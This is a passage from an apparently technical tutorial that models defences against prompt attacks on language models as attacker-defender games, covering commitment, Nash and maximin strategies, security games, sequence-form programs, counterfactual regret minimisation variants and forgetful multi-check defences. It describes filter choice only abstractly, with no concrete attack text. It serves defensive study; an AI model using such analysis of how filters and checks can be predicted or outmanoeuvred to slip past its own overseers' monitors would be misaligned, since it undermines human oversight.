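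Commitment becomes more valuable if running filter 1 also adds 0.1 to the defender's loss. The defender can then deter attacks with the least loss, about 0.03, by setting p just above 0.3. This deterrent is unstable without commitment, because if nobody attacks, the defender can reduce its loss by dropping filter 1, which makes attack 1 profitable again. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender runs filter 1 with probability 0.3, and the attacker uses attack 1 a fifth of the time and otherwise stays out. The defender's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 under filter 2 and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.12 under filter 1. A credible commitment therefore cuts the loss by about three quarters.

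### Unequal stakes

The case is more awkward when the two sides disagree about which successes matter most. This may be common with prompt attacks, where someone writes text to make a language model break its rules or to redirect it. Suppose attack 2, when it succeeds, harms the defender three times as much as attack 1, but the attacker values both successes equally. The attacker's gains are the original success rates, while the defender's losses are as follows.

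| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Attack 2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

If the defender runs filter 1 with probability p and filter 2 otherwise, it loses 0.6 − 0.5p to attack 1 and 0.6 + 1.5p to attack 2. Any use of filter 1 makes attack 2 more damaging, so the maximin strategy is to always run filter 2, which limits the loss to 0.6.

In theory, the defender does better by committing to a value of p. The attacker prefers attack 1 whenever p is below 0.4, and the defender would also rather face attack 1. A defender who commits to p just under 0.4 will lose about 0.4.

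This result depends on an accurate estimate of what the attacker wants. At p = 0.39, attack 1 succeeds at a rate of 0.405 and attack 2 at 0.395, so an attacker who values the second kind of success 3 per cent more than the first will choose attack 2. The defender's loss then rises from about 0.4 to about 1.2, twice the maximin figure.

The defender can leave a margin for error. At p = 0.3 it expects to lose 0.45, and the attacker would have to value attack 2 about 29 per cent more than attack 1 to switch. If the attacker does switch, the defender loses 1.05. For any p below 0.4, the defender loses 0.5p less than with the maximin strategy if it has predicted the attack correctly, and 1.5p more if it hasn't. Choosing such a p therefore lowers the expected loss only if the defender is more than 75 per cent sure of facing attack 1.

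This game passes the test for strategically zero-sum games, since the calculation gives −2 for the defender and −1 for the attacker. The defender's Nash mix is still 0.4. So a defender can play the Nash strategy of a zero-sum game and still lose far more than 0.4 when the attacker doesn't behave as predicted.

### Computing the best commitment

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute a strong Stackelberg equilibrium with linear programs, which minimise a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The method takes each attack k in turn and finds the best mix that would lead the attacker to choose it:

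- Minimise Σᵢ xᵢ L(i, k)
- subject to Σᵢ xᵢ G(i, k) ≥ Σᵢ xᵢ G(i, j) for every other attack j
- and Σᵢ xᵢ = 1, with every xᵢ ≥ 0

The first line is the defender's loss if the attacker uses attack k. The second line requires k to be a best response. Some programs may have no solution, because no mix makes that attack a best response. The defender solves the rest and uses the mix with the smallest loss.

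The unequal-stakes game needs two programs, one for each attack. For attack 1, the constraint is p ≤ 0.4, and minimising 0.6 − 0.5p gives p = 0.4 and a loss of 0.4. For attack 2, the constraint is p ≥ 0.4, and minimising 0.6 + 1.5p gives the same p and a loss of 1.2. The defender picks the first solution because its loss is lower. But the attacker is indifferent between the two attacks at p = 0.4, so the defender's loss depends on how the attacker breaks the tie. If the attacker breaks ties against the defender, the defender can get its loss as close to 0.4 as it likes but never reach it.

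With 20 filters and 20 attacks, this takes 20 linear programs with 20 variables each, which a computer solves very quickly. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) merges the separate programs into one.

In theory, computing a Nash equilibrium is harder in a general-sum game than in a zero-sum game, where a single linear program finds a player's equilibrium strategy. For two players, the general-sum problem is PPAD-complete. A solution always exists, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Finding the equilibrium that is best for the defender is NP-hard.

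The two approaches also need different information. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a defender who commits must know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker only needs to observe the defender's mix. In a Nash equilibrium without observation, the attacker must also know the defender's payoffs, which is harder to justify in practice. If the defender is unsure which of several types of attacker it faces, computing the best commitment is also NP-hard.

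### The maximin guarantee

A defender who knows little about the attacker's goals can fall back on its own losses. Write L(x, y) for the expected loss when the defender uses mix x and the attacker uses mix y, and let x̄ be the mix that minimises the largest possible loss. Then for any y at all,

L(x̄, y) ≤ max over y′ of L(x̄, y′) = min over x of [max over y′ of L(x, y′)]

This line doesn't include the attacker's gains, so the guarantee holds whether the attacker wants money, wants attention or acts at random, provided the table includes every attack they might use. No other mix of defences has a better guarantee.

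The maximin loss is also an upper limit on the defender's loss in any Nash equilibrium, because the defender plays a best response there and so can't lose more than it would by switching to x̄. If the defender can commit to a mix and the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the defender's loss is no higher than in any Nash equilibrium. The defender can commit to its Nash mix, and the attacker's equilibrium attacks are all best responses to that mix. The attacker then chooses the best response that harms the defender least, which can't be worse for the defender than the average of the equilibrium attacks.

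von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a stronger result, that commitment does at least as well as any correlated equilibrium, where a mediator's private recommendations guide both players and neither gains by disobeying.

The table compares the three approaches. Each entry gives the probability of filter 1, followed by the defender's loss. The loss is a worst case in the maximin column and a prediction in the other two.

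| Game | Maximin | Nash equilibrium | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4; 0.4 | 0.4; 0.4 | 0.4; 0.4 |
| Filter 1 costs the defender 0.1 | 0.4; 0.44 | 0.4; 0.44 | 0.4; 0.44 |
| Attack 1 costs the attacker 0.2 | 0.4; 0.4 | 0.2; 0.4 | 0.2; 0.3 |
| Attack 2 does triple harm | 0; 0.6 | 0.4; 0.6 | just under 0.4; about 0.4 |

In the last two games, the Nash mix has the same predicted loss as the maximin strategy but protects the defender less. With triple harm, the predicted loss of 0.6 depends on the attacker using attack 1 three quarters of the time. An attacker with no reason to keep to that proportion could inflict a loss of 1.2. A defender who can't commit therefore has little reason to prefer the Nash mix in either game.

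### Games that are nearly zero-sum

Often the two sides' interests are roughly but not exactly opposed. Suppose a zero-sum table Z exists such that L and G are each within e of Z in every cell. Let x* and y* be the minimax strategies for Z. If the attacker switches to any other mix y′, then

G(x*, y′) ≤ Z(x*, y′) + e ≤ Z(x*, y*) + e ≤ G(x*, y*) + 2e

As in the bound on payoff errors, the outer steps switch tables at a cost of at most e each. The middle step holds because y* is a best response to x* in Z. The defender's case is the mirror image. For any other mix x′,

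L(x′, y*) ≥ Z(x′, y*) − e ≥ Z(x*, y*) − e ≥ L(x*, y*) − 2e

The pair is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the real game with epsilon equal to 2e.

If v is the value of Z, a defender who plays the zero-sum solution x* loses at most v + e against any attack. An attack that is a best response under G is within 2e of a best response under Z, so whatever strategy the defender commits to, they lose at least v − 2e in Z and at least v − 3e in reality. Playing x* therefore loses the defender at most 4e more than the best commitment would.

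Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs changes no decisions, so the defender can add whichever constant to the attacker's table makes e smallest. In the game where using attack 1 reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.2, G is 0.2 below L for attack 1 and equal to L for attack 2. After adding 0.1 to all of G, it is 0.1 below L for attack 1 and 0.1 above L for attack 2. A table halfway between the two is then within 0.05 of both, so the bound on epsilon is 0.1. Solving the halfway table gives p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, and the most either player can gain by deviating is 0.05.

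With triple harm, L exceeds G by 0 to 1.4. The same method gives e = 0.35 and an epsilon of 0.7. This bound is larger than the maximin loss, so it gives the defender no useful assurance.

If the payoffs are estimates with errors of at most d, the defender can replace e with e + d in all these bounds.

### When Stackelberg, Nash and maximin strategies coincide

In a finite zero-sum game, the three approaches select the same strategies for the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues asked how much of this agreement holds in security games, a class of general-sum games developed for problems such as airport patrols. A defender assigns a limited number of guards to targets, and an attacker picks one target. Guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the amounts can differ freely between targets and between players.

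The two-filter example has this form if each attack is treated as a target and each filter guards against one of them. Filter 1 cuts attack 1's success rate from 0.6 to 0.1, and filter 2 cuts attack 2's from 0.7 to 0.2. The attack-cost and triple-harm versions also have this form.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in any security game, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. To find them, the defender can ignore its own losses and solve the zero-sum game built from the attacker's gains. The proof reweights the attack probabilities, because the defender's choice depends on the chance of an attack on each target multiplied by the benefit of guarding it. In the triple-harm game, the attacker uses attack 1 with probability 0.75, and the benefits of guarding are 0.5 for attack 1 and 1.5 for attack 2. Both products are 0.375, so the defender is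 indifferent between guarding against attack 1 and attack 2, as it would be against an even split in the original game.

The defender therefore can't pick the wrong Nash equilibrium, because any of its equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's.

The defender's best commitment, called its Stackelberg strategy, is also a Nash strategy if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. If a commitment left the attacker with more than the minimum possible payoff, the defender could improve it by increasing protection on all of the attacker's favourite targets while keeping them the favourites. The defender would then lose less whichever of them was attacked. This may require cutting protection elsewhere, which is why guards must be free to cover only part of a group. Under this condition, a defender can use the Stackelberg strategy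 without knowing whether attackers can observe its mixed strategy.

The agreement does not extend to maximin. In the three-target game above, the Nash strategy guards each target a third of the time, because the attacker values them equally. The maximin strategy guards them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. A capture at the first target is worth least to the defender, so the defender must guard it most often to get the same expected payoff whichever target is attacked.

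If a guard must cover every target in a group and cannot cover only some of them, the Stackelberg and Nash strategies can differ sharply. In another of the paper's examples, a single guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker has no interest in targets 3 and 4.

| | Target 1 guarded | Target 1 unguarded | Target 2 guarded | Target 2 unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
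| Defender's payoff | 10 | 9 | −2 | −3 |
| Attacker's payoff | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The defender much prefers an attack on target 1. By committing to guard the first pair half the time, it makes both targets worth 3.5 to the attacker, who breaks the tie by attacking target 1. The defender gets 9.5. Without commitment, the defender has no reason to guard targets that nobody will attack, so it always guards the first pair. The attacker then does better by attacking target 2, and the defender gets −2.

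A Stackelberg strategy may also fail to be a Nash strategy when the attacker can hit several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with one guard, two simultaneous attacks and three targets. The defender loses 11 if the most sensitive target is attacked while unguarded and 10 if it is attacked while guarded. An attack on either of the other two loses the defender 3 if the target is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. A defender who commits to a strategy first guards the sensitive target two thirds of the time to steer attacks away from it, and loses 5 in total. When both sides move simultaneously, guarding that target would reduce the loss from an attack by only 1, so the defender leaves it unguarded and loses 12.5 in total. In their experiments on many games, the Stackelberg strategy was almost always also a Nash strategy when the attacker had one target, but often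 was not when the attacker had several.

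## Solving games in which both sides remember everything

The methods below apply to two-player zero-sum games in which both players have perfect recall. Korzhyk and colleagues' result on security games shows that methods for zero-sum games can be useful even when the two sides' stakes differ. A single linear program can solve a small game exactly. For larger games, the usual choice is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which improves a pair of strategies through repeated simulated play.

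### The linear program for a payoff table

As before, xᵢ is the probability of filter i and u(i, j) is the success rate of attack j against it. The defender solves this program:

- Minimise w
- subject to Σᵢ xᵢ u(i, j) ≤ w for every attack j
- and Σᵢ xᵢ = 1, with every xᵢ ≥ 0

The second line keeps every attack's success rate at or below w, so the smallest possible w is the value of the game. In the two-filter example the constraints are 0.6 − 0.5p ≤ w and 0.2 + 0.5p ≤ w. The smallest w that satisfies both is 0.4, at p = 0.4.

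The attacker has a matching program that maximises its guaranteed success rate. The two programs are duals, so they have the same optimal value, and solving one also solves the other. The solver attaches a multiplier to each attack's constraint, and these multipliers are the attacker's equilibrium probabilities, here 0.5 each. If an attack's multiplier is zero, the defender can't lower the value of the game by improving the filters against that attack alone.

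### The sequence form

In a game with several moves, a payoff table of complete plans soon becomes too large for this program. Behaviour strategies are far more compact, but the probability of reaching an ending is the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it, so the expected payoff isn't linear in those probabilities. Bernhard von Stengel solved this problem with the sequence form, which he published in 1996 in a paper of his own and in another with Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo.

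A sequence is the list of one player's own choices on the way to a point in the tree. The program has one variable for each sequence, equal to the product of the probabilities with which the player makes those choices. In the earlier two-checkpoint example, the defender put weight 0.2 on "1 then 1", 0.2 on "1 then 2" and 0.6 on "2 then 2". The variables are then:

- x(1) = 0.4 and x(2) = 0.6
- x(1, 1) = 0.2 and x(1, 2) = 0.2
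- x(2, 1) = 0 and x(2, 2) = 0.6

Dividing x(1, 1) by x(1) recovers the behaviour strategy's probability of 0.5 for repeating filter 1.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, state the constraints on these variables compactly. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at each information set I the weights of the possible continuations add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there:

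Σₐ x(I, a) = x(parent of I)

Perfect recall is essential here, because it ensures that each information set has only one parent sequence.

Each ending of the game involves one defender sequence s and one attacker sequence t. Its probability is x(s) × y(t) × the probability of the chance events, which is linear in x when y is fixed. Let A(s, t) be the total payoff to the attacker from endings with sequences s and t, with each payoff multiplied by its chance probability. The defender's program is then to minimise v₀, the value of the attacker's best response, subject to the constraints on x and to one inequality for each attacker action a at each attacker information set I:

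v(I) ≥ Σₛ x(s) A(s, Ia) + Σ v(I′)

Here Ia is the sequence that ends with action a at I, and the last sum runs over the attacker information sets I′ that can come next. A similar inequality for the empty sequence links v₀ to the attacker's first information sets. Together these inequalities describe how the attacker would find a best response by working backwards through the tree.

Using sequences instead of complete plans makes the representation of a game much smaller. In Kuhn poker, each player has 64 complete plans but only 13 sequences, and the payoff table has 30 non-zero entries, one for each ending. In a partially observable stochastic game with two actions and two observations per stage, a player has more than two billion plans over five stages but only 683 sequences.

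### How CFR works

A linear-programming solver needs memory beyond what it takes to store the game, so very large game trees need a method that stores only a few numbers per action. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) for this purpose in 2007. A player's regret for an action is how much better the player would have done by always choosing that action instead of making the choices it did. CFR keeps a running total of regret for each action at every information set and shifts probability towards actions with positive totals.

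*GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes each iteration in four steps. Let σ be the current pair of strategies, and let π₋ᵢ(h) be the probability that chance and player i's opponent make the choices that lead to position h.

1. Calculate the counterfactual value of each action a at each information set I, where uᵢ(h, a) is player i's expected payoff if it takes action a at h and both players then follow σ:

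 vᵢ(I, a) = Σ over h in I of π₋ᵢ(h) uᵢ(h, a)

 The value of the information set is the average under the current strategy, vᵢ(I) = Σₐ σ(I, a) vᵢ(I, a).

2. Add the difference to the action's total regret:

 R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + vᵢ(I, a) − vᵢ(I)

3. Choose the next strategy by regret matching, which makes each probability proportional to positive regret. With R₊ = max(R, 0),

 σ(I, a) = R₊(I, a) / Σ over a′ of R₊(I, a′)

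 If no action has positive regret, the player chooses evenly.

4. Update the average strategy, giving each iteration t a weight equal to πᵢᵗ(I), the probability that the player's own choices would lead to I:

 σ̄(I, a) = Σₜ πᵢᵗ(I) σᵗ(I, a) / Σₜ πᵢᵗ(I)

The first step leaves out the player's own choices so that the player can keep learning about positions it currently avoids. If a defender never runs filter 1 at the first checkpoint, an ordinary expected value would put zero weight on everything that happens after filter 1, so the defender could never learn that filter 1 works well with a better choice at the second checkpoint.

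The fourth step puts those choices back by weighting each iteration's strategy by the defender's probability of reaching the decision. Suppose that in one iteration the defender reaches the second checkpoint after filter 1 with probability 0.9 and always repeats filter 1. In the next iteration, it gets there with probability 0.1 and always switches to filter 2. The weighted average repeats filter 1 at that checkpoint 90 per cent of the time, whereas a simple average would repeat it half the time. The defender would also repeat it 90 per cent of the time if it tossed a coin beforehand to choose between the two strategies.

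### Three rounds on the two-filter example

In the two-filter example, each player has one information set, so CFR reduces to regret matching. The attacker's regret for an attack is that attack's success rate minus the rate the attacker actually achieved. The defender's regret for a filter is the success rate the defender actually conceded minus the rate that filter would have conceded. Both players start with equal probability on each option and update simultaneously. The last two columns give total regrets at the end of each round.

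| Round | Probability of filter 1 | Probability of attack 1 | Success rate | Attacker's regrets (attack 1, attack 2) | Defender's regrets (filter 1, filter 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.05, +0.05 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.15, +0.05 | −0.25, +0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.25, +0.05 | −0.75, +0.25 |

In round 1, attack 1 would have succeeded at a rate of 0.35 and attack 2 at 0.45, while the attacker's even mix achieved 0.40. Only attack 2 has positive regret, so the attacker uses it in round 2. The defender still mixes evenly in round 2 because both filters did equally well in round 1. Attack 2 succeeds at a rate of 0.7 against filter 1 and 0.2 against filter 2, so the defender runs filter 2 in round 3. The attacker uses attack 2 again in that round and succeeds at a rate of 0.2. Attack 1 would have succeeded at 0.6, so its regret rises by 0.4 to 0.25,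 while attack 2's regret is 0.05. In round 4 the attacker therefore uses attack 1 with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 5/6.

Over the three rounds, the defender ran filter 1 with an average probability of 1/3, and the attacker used attack 1 with an average probability of 1/6. The defender's average strategy has an exploitability of 0.033, down from 0.05 for the even mix it started with. The attacker's average strategy has an exploitability of 0.133, up from 0 for the even mix, which is the attacker's optimal strategy in this game. Under CFR, exploitability does not necessarily fall in every round.

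### Why low regret gives an approximate equilibrium

Let xₜ and yₜ be the mixes in round t, x̄ and ȳ their averages over T rounds, and c the average success rate over those rounds. Because u is linear in each mix, the players' average regrets are

- Attacker: r_A = max over y of u(x̄, y) − c
- Defender: r_D = c − min over x of u(x, ȳ)

Adding them cancels c:

max over y of u(x̄, y) − min over x of u(x, ȳ) = r_A + r_D

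The left-hand side is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities. In the worked example, both average regrets are 0.25 / 3 = 0.083, which add up to 0.167, as do the exploitabilities, 0.033 and 0.133. Li and Huang (2026) prove the same identity for weighted averages in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* If both average regrets are at most ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing its strategy alone, so the average strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

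This argument holds only for zero-sum games. In a general-sum game, the players' average payoffs don't cancel, so low regret does not guarantee that the average strategies are an approximate equilibrium. If a game passes the test for strategically zero-sum games, the defender can convert it to a zero-sum game and then use CFR.

It remains to show that regret matching keeps regret low. In any round, the current strategy's average regret over its own actions is zero, because it can't do better than itself. Regret matching makes this strategy proportional to the positive total regrets, so the new regrets r satisfy Σₐ R₊(a) r(a) = 0. The cross term therefore vanishes when we expand the square:

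Σₐ (R₊(a) + r(a))² = Σₐ R₊(a)² + Σₐ r(a)²

If there are A actions and each round's regrets are at most D in size, the sum of the squared positive total regrets grows by at most AD² per round. After T rounds, no action's total regret can exceed D√(AT), so its average regret is at most D√(A/T).

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that in a full game tree a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. After T iterations, the error in the average strategies is therefore at most a constant divided by √T, and the constant grows with the number of information sets. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations. In the two-filter example, D is 0.6 for the attacker and 0.5 for the defender, and the bound guarantees a combined error below 0.01 after about 24,200 iterations.

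### Average and last strategies

The guarantee covers the average strategies, not the latest ones, which can keep cycling. In round 3 of the example, the defender always runs filter 2. That strategy has an exploitability of 0.2, compared with only 0.033 for the defender's average strategy. A defender who deploys the strategy from the last iteration can therefore have a predictable defence even when the solver has worked correctly.

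Li and Huang found the same problem in much longer runs. They tested a variant of regret matching, in which one player acts on a forecast of its next regret, on four two-by-two games for a million iterations. In 52 to 82 per cent of the late rounds, that player's latest strategy was a single action, which a best-responding opponent could exploit for at least 0.57. With a different update order, described below, the latest strategies stayed within 0.04 of the equilibrium probabilities. Some modified algorithms have guarantees for the last strategy, but standard CFR does not.

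### Variants of CFR

CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets negative total regrets to zero after every iteration and gives later iterations more weight in the average. In the two-filter example, the reset helps the defender return to filter 1 sooner when the attacker goes back to attack 1. Under plain regret matching, filter 1 has a total regret of −0.75 after round 3, and the defender doesn't use it again until round 6, and then with probability 0.25. With the reset, filter 1's total is zero after round 3, and the defender uses the filter in round 5 with probability 0.61.

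Discounted CFR shrinks old regrets more gradually than CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero. At iteration t, it multiplies positive totals by t^α/(t^α + 1) and negative totals by t^β/(t^β + 1). With the usual settings of α = 1.5 and β = 0, it halves negative totals at every iteration but reduces positive totals by only 3 per cent at iteration 10. Predictive CFR+ keeps the reset and adds a forecast of the next regret, usually the latest regret, before choosing a strategy.

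In the GPU-CFR paper, Li and Huang compared these methods on twelve games using the same program. The table gives results for four of the games after 1,000 iterations in which the players updated in turn. The figures are in millionths of a payoff unit, averaged over the two players. Payoff scales differ between games, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Game | CFR | CFR+ | Discounted CFR | Predictive CFR+ |
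|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 618 | 87 | 199 | 0.02 |
| Goofspiel (a bidding game) with five cards | 14,400 | 386 | 273 | 62 |
| Battleship | 4,030 | 825 | 818 | 0.2 |
| No-limit hold'em after the fourth shared card | 52,500 | 933 | 270 | 994 |

When the players updated in turn, predictive CFR+ was best on six of the twelve games and discounted CFR on the other six. When they updated simultaneously, predictive CFR+ was best on eleven.

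Monte Carlo CFR visits only a random part of the tree in each iteration. It divides each sampled payoff by the probability of sampling it, so the estimated regrets are correct on average. Each iteration takes much less computation but gives noisier estimates, so the method needs more iterations. Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals at no-limit hold'em, used this method, typically on 196 machines according to Kim and Sandholm.

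First-order methods work directly on the sequence form. The defender's worst-case loss has sharp corners where the attacker's best response changes, and these corners slow down gradient methods. The excessive gap technique smooths them by adding a penalty term, then reduces the penalty as it approaches the solution. Its guaranteed error falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of iterations, which is a better rate than CFR's.

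| Method | Main memory use | Work per iteration | Guaranteed error after T iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | Sequence-form table and the solver's working space | Solves the whole program | Exact at completion, apart from rounding |
| CFR, CFR+ and discounted CFR | Two numbers per action | Whole tree | Proportional to 1/√T |
| Predictive CFR+ | Two numbers per action, plus the forecast | Whole tree | Proportional to 1/√T, better if forecasts are accurate |
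| Monte Carlo CFR | Two numbers per action | Sampled part of the tree | Proportional to 1/√T with high probability, with a larger constant |
| Excessive gap technique | A few numbers per sequence, plus the payoffs | Whole tree | Proportional to 1/T |

These guarantees are a poor guide to speed in practice. CFR+ and plain CFR have the same worst-case rate, but CFR+ was 56 times more accurate on the hold'em game in the first table.

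### Heads-up limit hold'em

*Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (Michael Bowling and colleagues, 2015) reports the largest demonstration of these methods, the solution of a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.4 × 10¹³ after merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits. According to Fu and colleagues, plain CFR would need 523 terabytes of memory to solve it.

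The team used CFR+ and compressed the stored values. Their program, Cepheus, ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. According to Kim and Sandholm, one machine handled the first two betting rounds and sent probabilities to other machines, which worked through the later rounds and returned values. The first machine and the others had to wait for each other in every iteration.

The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand, averaged over the two seats. The authors called the game "essentially solved" because a human couldn't detect such a small loss in a lifetime. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day plays about 61 million hands in 70 years. The standard deviation of results is about five big blinds per hand, so the player's average result over those hands has a standard error of 0.64 thousandths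 of a big blind. Even a perfect opponent would probably not win by enough to rule out luck at the usual 95 per cent level.

### Alternating updates

Cepheus updated the players in turn, which is now standard. In the two-filter example, if the attacker updates first, the defender calculates its regrets against the attacker's new choice of attack 2 and switches to filter 2 in round 2 instead of round 3.

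Li and Huang measured the benefit of alternating updates using the update rule from CFR+. After 20,000 iterations on 47 payoff tables, alternating updates left total exploitability a median of 41 times smaller than simultaneous updates did. After 10,000 iterations on game trees, it was 119 times smaller on Kuhn poker and 321 times smaller on Leduc poker, but only 3 to 8 times smaller on three versions of liar's dice, a bluffing game.

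A common explanation is that alternation works like an accurate forecast of the opponent's next move. In a test of this explanation, one player received the same fresh information but used it only as a temporary forecast, without adding it to the stored regrets. The result was 33 times worse than alternation at the median. The theorem separating the two methods relies on an assumption that was checked only in finite runs, so it is not yet a complete explanation.

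They also derived an exact formula for the gain. With alternating updates, and with the first player's average taken over its updated strategies, total exploitability equals the sum of the players' average regrets minus the average amount that the first player's updates gain against the opponent's current strategy. For the CFR+ rule, this subtracted amount is never negative. At the median, it accounted for about 40 per cent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and lower regrets accounted for the rest.

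The GPU-CFR comparison supports the practical advice. Alternating updates gave lower exploitability in 44 of 48 combinations of game and method after the same number of iterations. An alternating iteration takes roughly twice as much work in that program, but alternating updates were still better in 41 combinations after allowing for this.

### Faster hardware and software

Three 2026 papers make each iteration faster. Kim and Sandholm rewrite CFR as operations on sparse matrices, which a graphics processor (GPU) can carry out in parallel. Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, divide each iteration into seven stages and share them between five processor threads and a GPU. Because the tree never changes during a solve, GPU-CFR works out the sequence of operations once, records it, and replays it with new numbers in each iteration.

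| Program | Test games | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-matrix CFR | Seven games, from 58 to more than 50 million nodes | OpenSpiel's C++ code on a CPU | From 360 times slower (Kuhn poker) to 4,100 times faster (large battleship) |
| Real-time parallel CFR | No-limit hold'em, more than a billion positions | The same program on one thread | 3.3 to 3.4 times faster once shared cards are on the table |
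| Real-time parallel CFR | One final-round hold'em game with 93 nodes | PokerRL, an open-source poker solver | About 7 times less exploitable after equal time |
| GPU-CFR | Eight games, from 54 to 275,983 information sets | Sparse-matrix CFR on the same GPU | 30 to 80 times faster per iteration |
| GPU-CFR | The four of those games with the most information sets | LiteEFG, an open-source solver, on one CPU thread | 14 to 258 times faster per iteration |

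Much of the range in speed-ups comes from the choice of baseline. On Leduc poker, LiteEFG takes 1.2 milliseconds per iteration and OpenSpiel's Python code takes 139, so a program can be much faster than the Python code and still slower than LiteEFG. Kim and Sandholm acknowledge that comparing a GPU with a CPU isn't entirely fair. Their introduction gives a maximum speed-up of 3,413 times over the C++ code, but their results give 4,100.

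In the GPU-CFR paper, Li and Huang claim that theirs is the first GPU solver to beat efficient CPU code. This claim needs qualifying, because in their own timings the earlier sparse-matrix GPU program beats LiteEFG, which runs on a CPU, on four of the eight games, although it loses on all eight to GPU-CFR's own code running on eight CPU threads. LiteEFG is the fastest program on the two smallest games.

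Comparing solvers by time per iteration can also be misleading. On a large hold'em endgame from Libratus, GPU-CFR completed 200 iterations 870 times faster than LiteEFG, but its strategy was then about six times as exploitable. GPU-CFR needed 1,000 iterations to reach a slightly better result than LiteEFG's, which makes it about 200 times faster for similar quality. The sparse-matrix program was slightly faster than GPU-CFR on this game.

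Real-time play depends on how many iterations a solver can complete in the time available. The parallel hold'em solver takes about 50 milliseconds per iteration, so it can run roughly 100 in five seconds, although the paper's abstract gives the number as hundreds.

### Choosing a method

A defender with a single payoff table should use the linear program. It is exact, needs no tuning, and shows which attacks limit the defence. For a defence with several stages, the sequence-form program is the natural first choice if the solver has enough memory.

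If the tree is too large for that but small enough to go through in every iteration, CFR with alternating updates is the better option. Discounted CFR and predictive CFR+ are both good candidates. Each did best on half of the twelve test games, so it makes sense to run both briefly and keep the one whose average strategy is less exploitable. The excessive gap technique is an alternative when a faster guaranteed convergence rate matters more than simplicity.

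A GPU is worth the setup only for larger trees. GPU-CFR uses about 570 bytes per node on its largest test game, so an 80-gigabyte card could hold roughly 140 million nodes if memory use grows in proportion to tree size. Monte Carlo CFR can still make progress when a full pass through the tree takes too long. If even the regrets won't fit in memory, the defender needs a smaller model of the game or a neural version of CFR.

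When to stop solving depends on how accurate the payoffs are, because true exploitability is bounded by 2d + ε, as given earlier. If payoff errors are at most d = 0.05, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the bound only from 0.11 to 0.101. Halving d instead, by running four times as many tests, lowers it to 0.06.

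## Solving games in which the defender forgets or cannot coordinate

The sequence form and CFR require players who remember everything they have seen and done. Many defences lack such memory. A stateless filter, for example, keeps no record of earlier requests. As Thompson noted, a team whose members can't communicate, such as guards at separate posts, can also count as a single forgetful player. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give two more examples: systems that delete data for privacy reasons and programs that run as many copies at once. Solvers can also introduce imperfect recall by discarding part of a player's memory to make a large game small enough to solve.

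### Two checks that must agree

Suppose an attacker picks one of two targets, A or B. Each request passes through two checks, and each check has time to inspect only one target. The defender stops the attack only if both checks inspect the target under attack. The attacker can't see which target each check inspects.

If a single coin toss decides which target both checks inspect, they both inspect A half the time and B the other half, so they stop half of all attacks. If a separate toss decides for each check, both inspect the right target only a quarter of the time.

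No other independent probabilities guarantee more. If the first check inspects A with probability a and the second with probability b, they stop a share ab of attacks on A and (1 − a)(1 − b) of attacks on B. The square root of a product of two numbers never exceeds their average, so

√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) ≤ (a + b)/2 + (2 − a − b)/2 = 1

At least one of the two square roots is therefore at most 1/2, so the attacker can choose a target where the stop rate is at most 1/4.

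The relative gap between shared and independent draws widens with more checks and targets. With k targets and n checks that must all agree, a shared draw stops 1/k of attacks, while independent draws stop 1/kⁿ. For two targets and three checks, a shared draw stops half of attacks and independent draws stop an eighth.

### Why there may be no equilibrium

With independent draws, the most the defender can guarantee is to stop 1/4 of attacks. If the attacker must choose its probabilities first and attacks each target half the time, the defender can stop half the attacks by inspecting A at both checks. The attacker can't lower this figure, because the defender can always inspect the likelier target at both checks. The maximin value is therefore 1/4 and the minimax value is 1/2. If the players had perfect recall, the two values would be equal by the minimax theorem.

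The theorem fails because forgetful players can't average their strategies. Inspecting A at both checks stops every attack on A and none on B, and inspecting B at both does the reverse. Averaging the two would give a stop rate of 1/2 for each target. Independent checks can't achieve this, because the square roots of their two stop rates can add up to at most 1, and the square roots of 1/2 and 1/2 add up to about 1.41.

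The game also has no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. If the attacker favours one target, the defender's only best response is to inspect that target at both checks. If the attacker chooses evenly, the defender's only best responses are to inspect A at both checks or B at both checks. In either case, the attacker then prefers the unguarded target.

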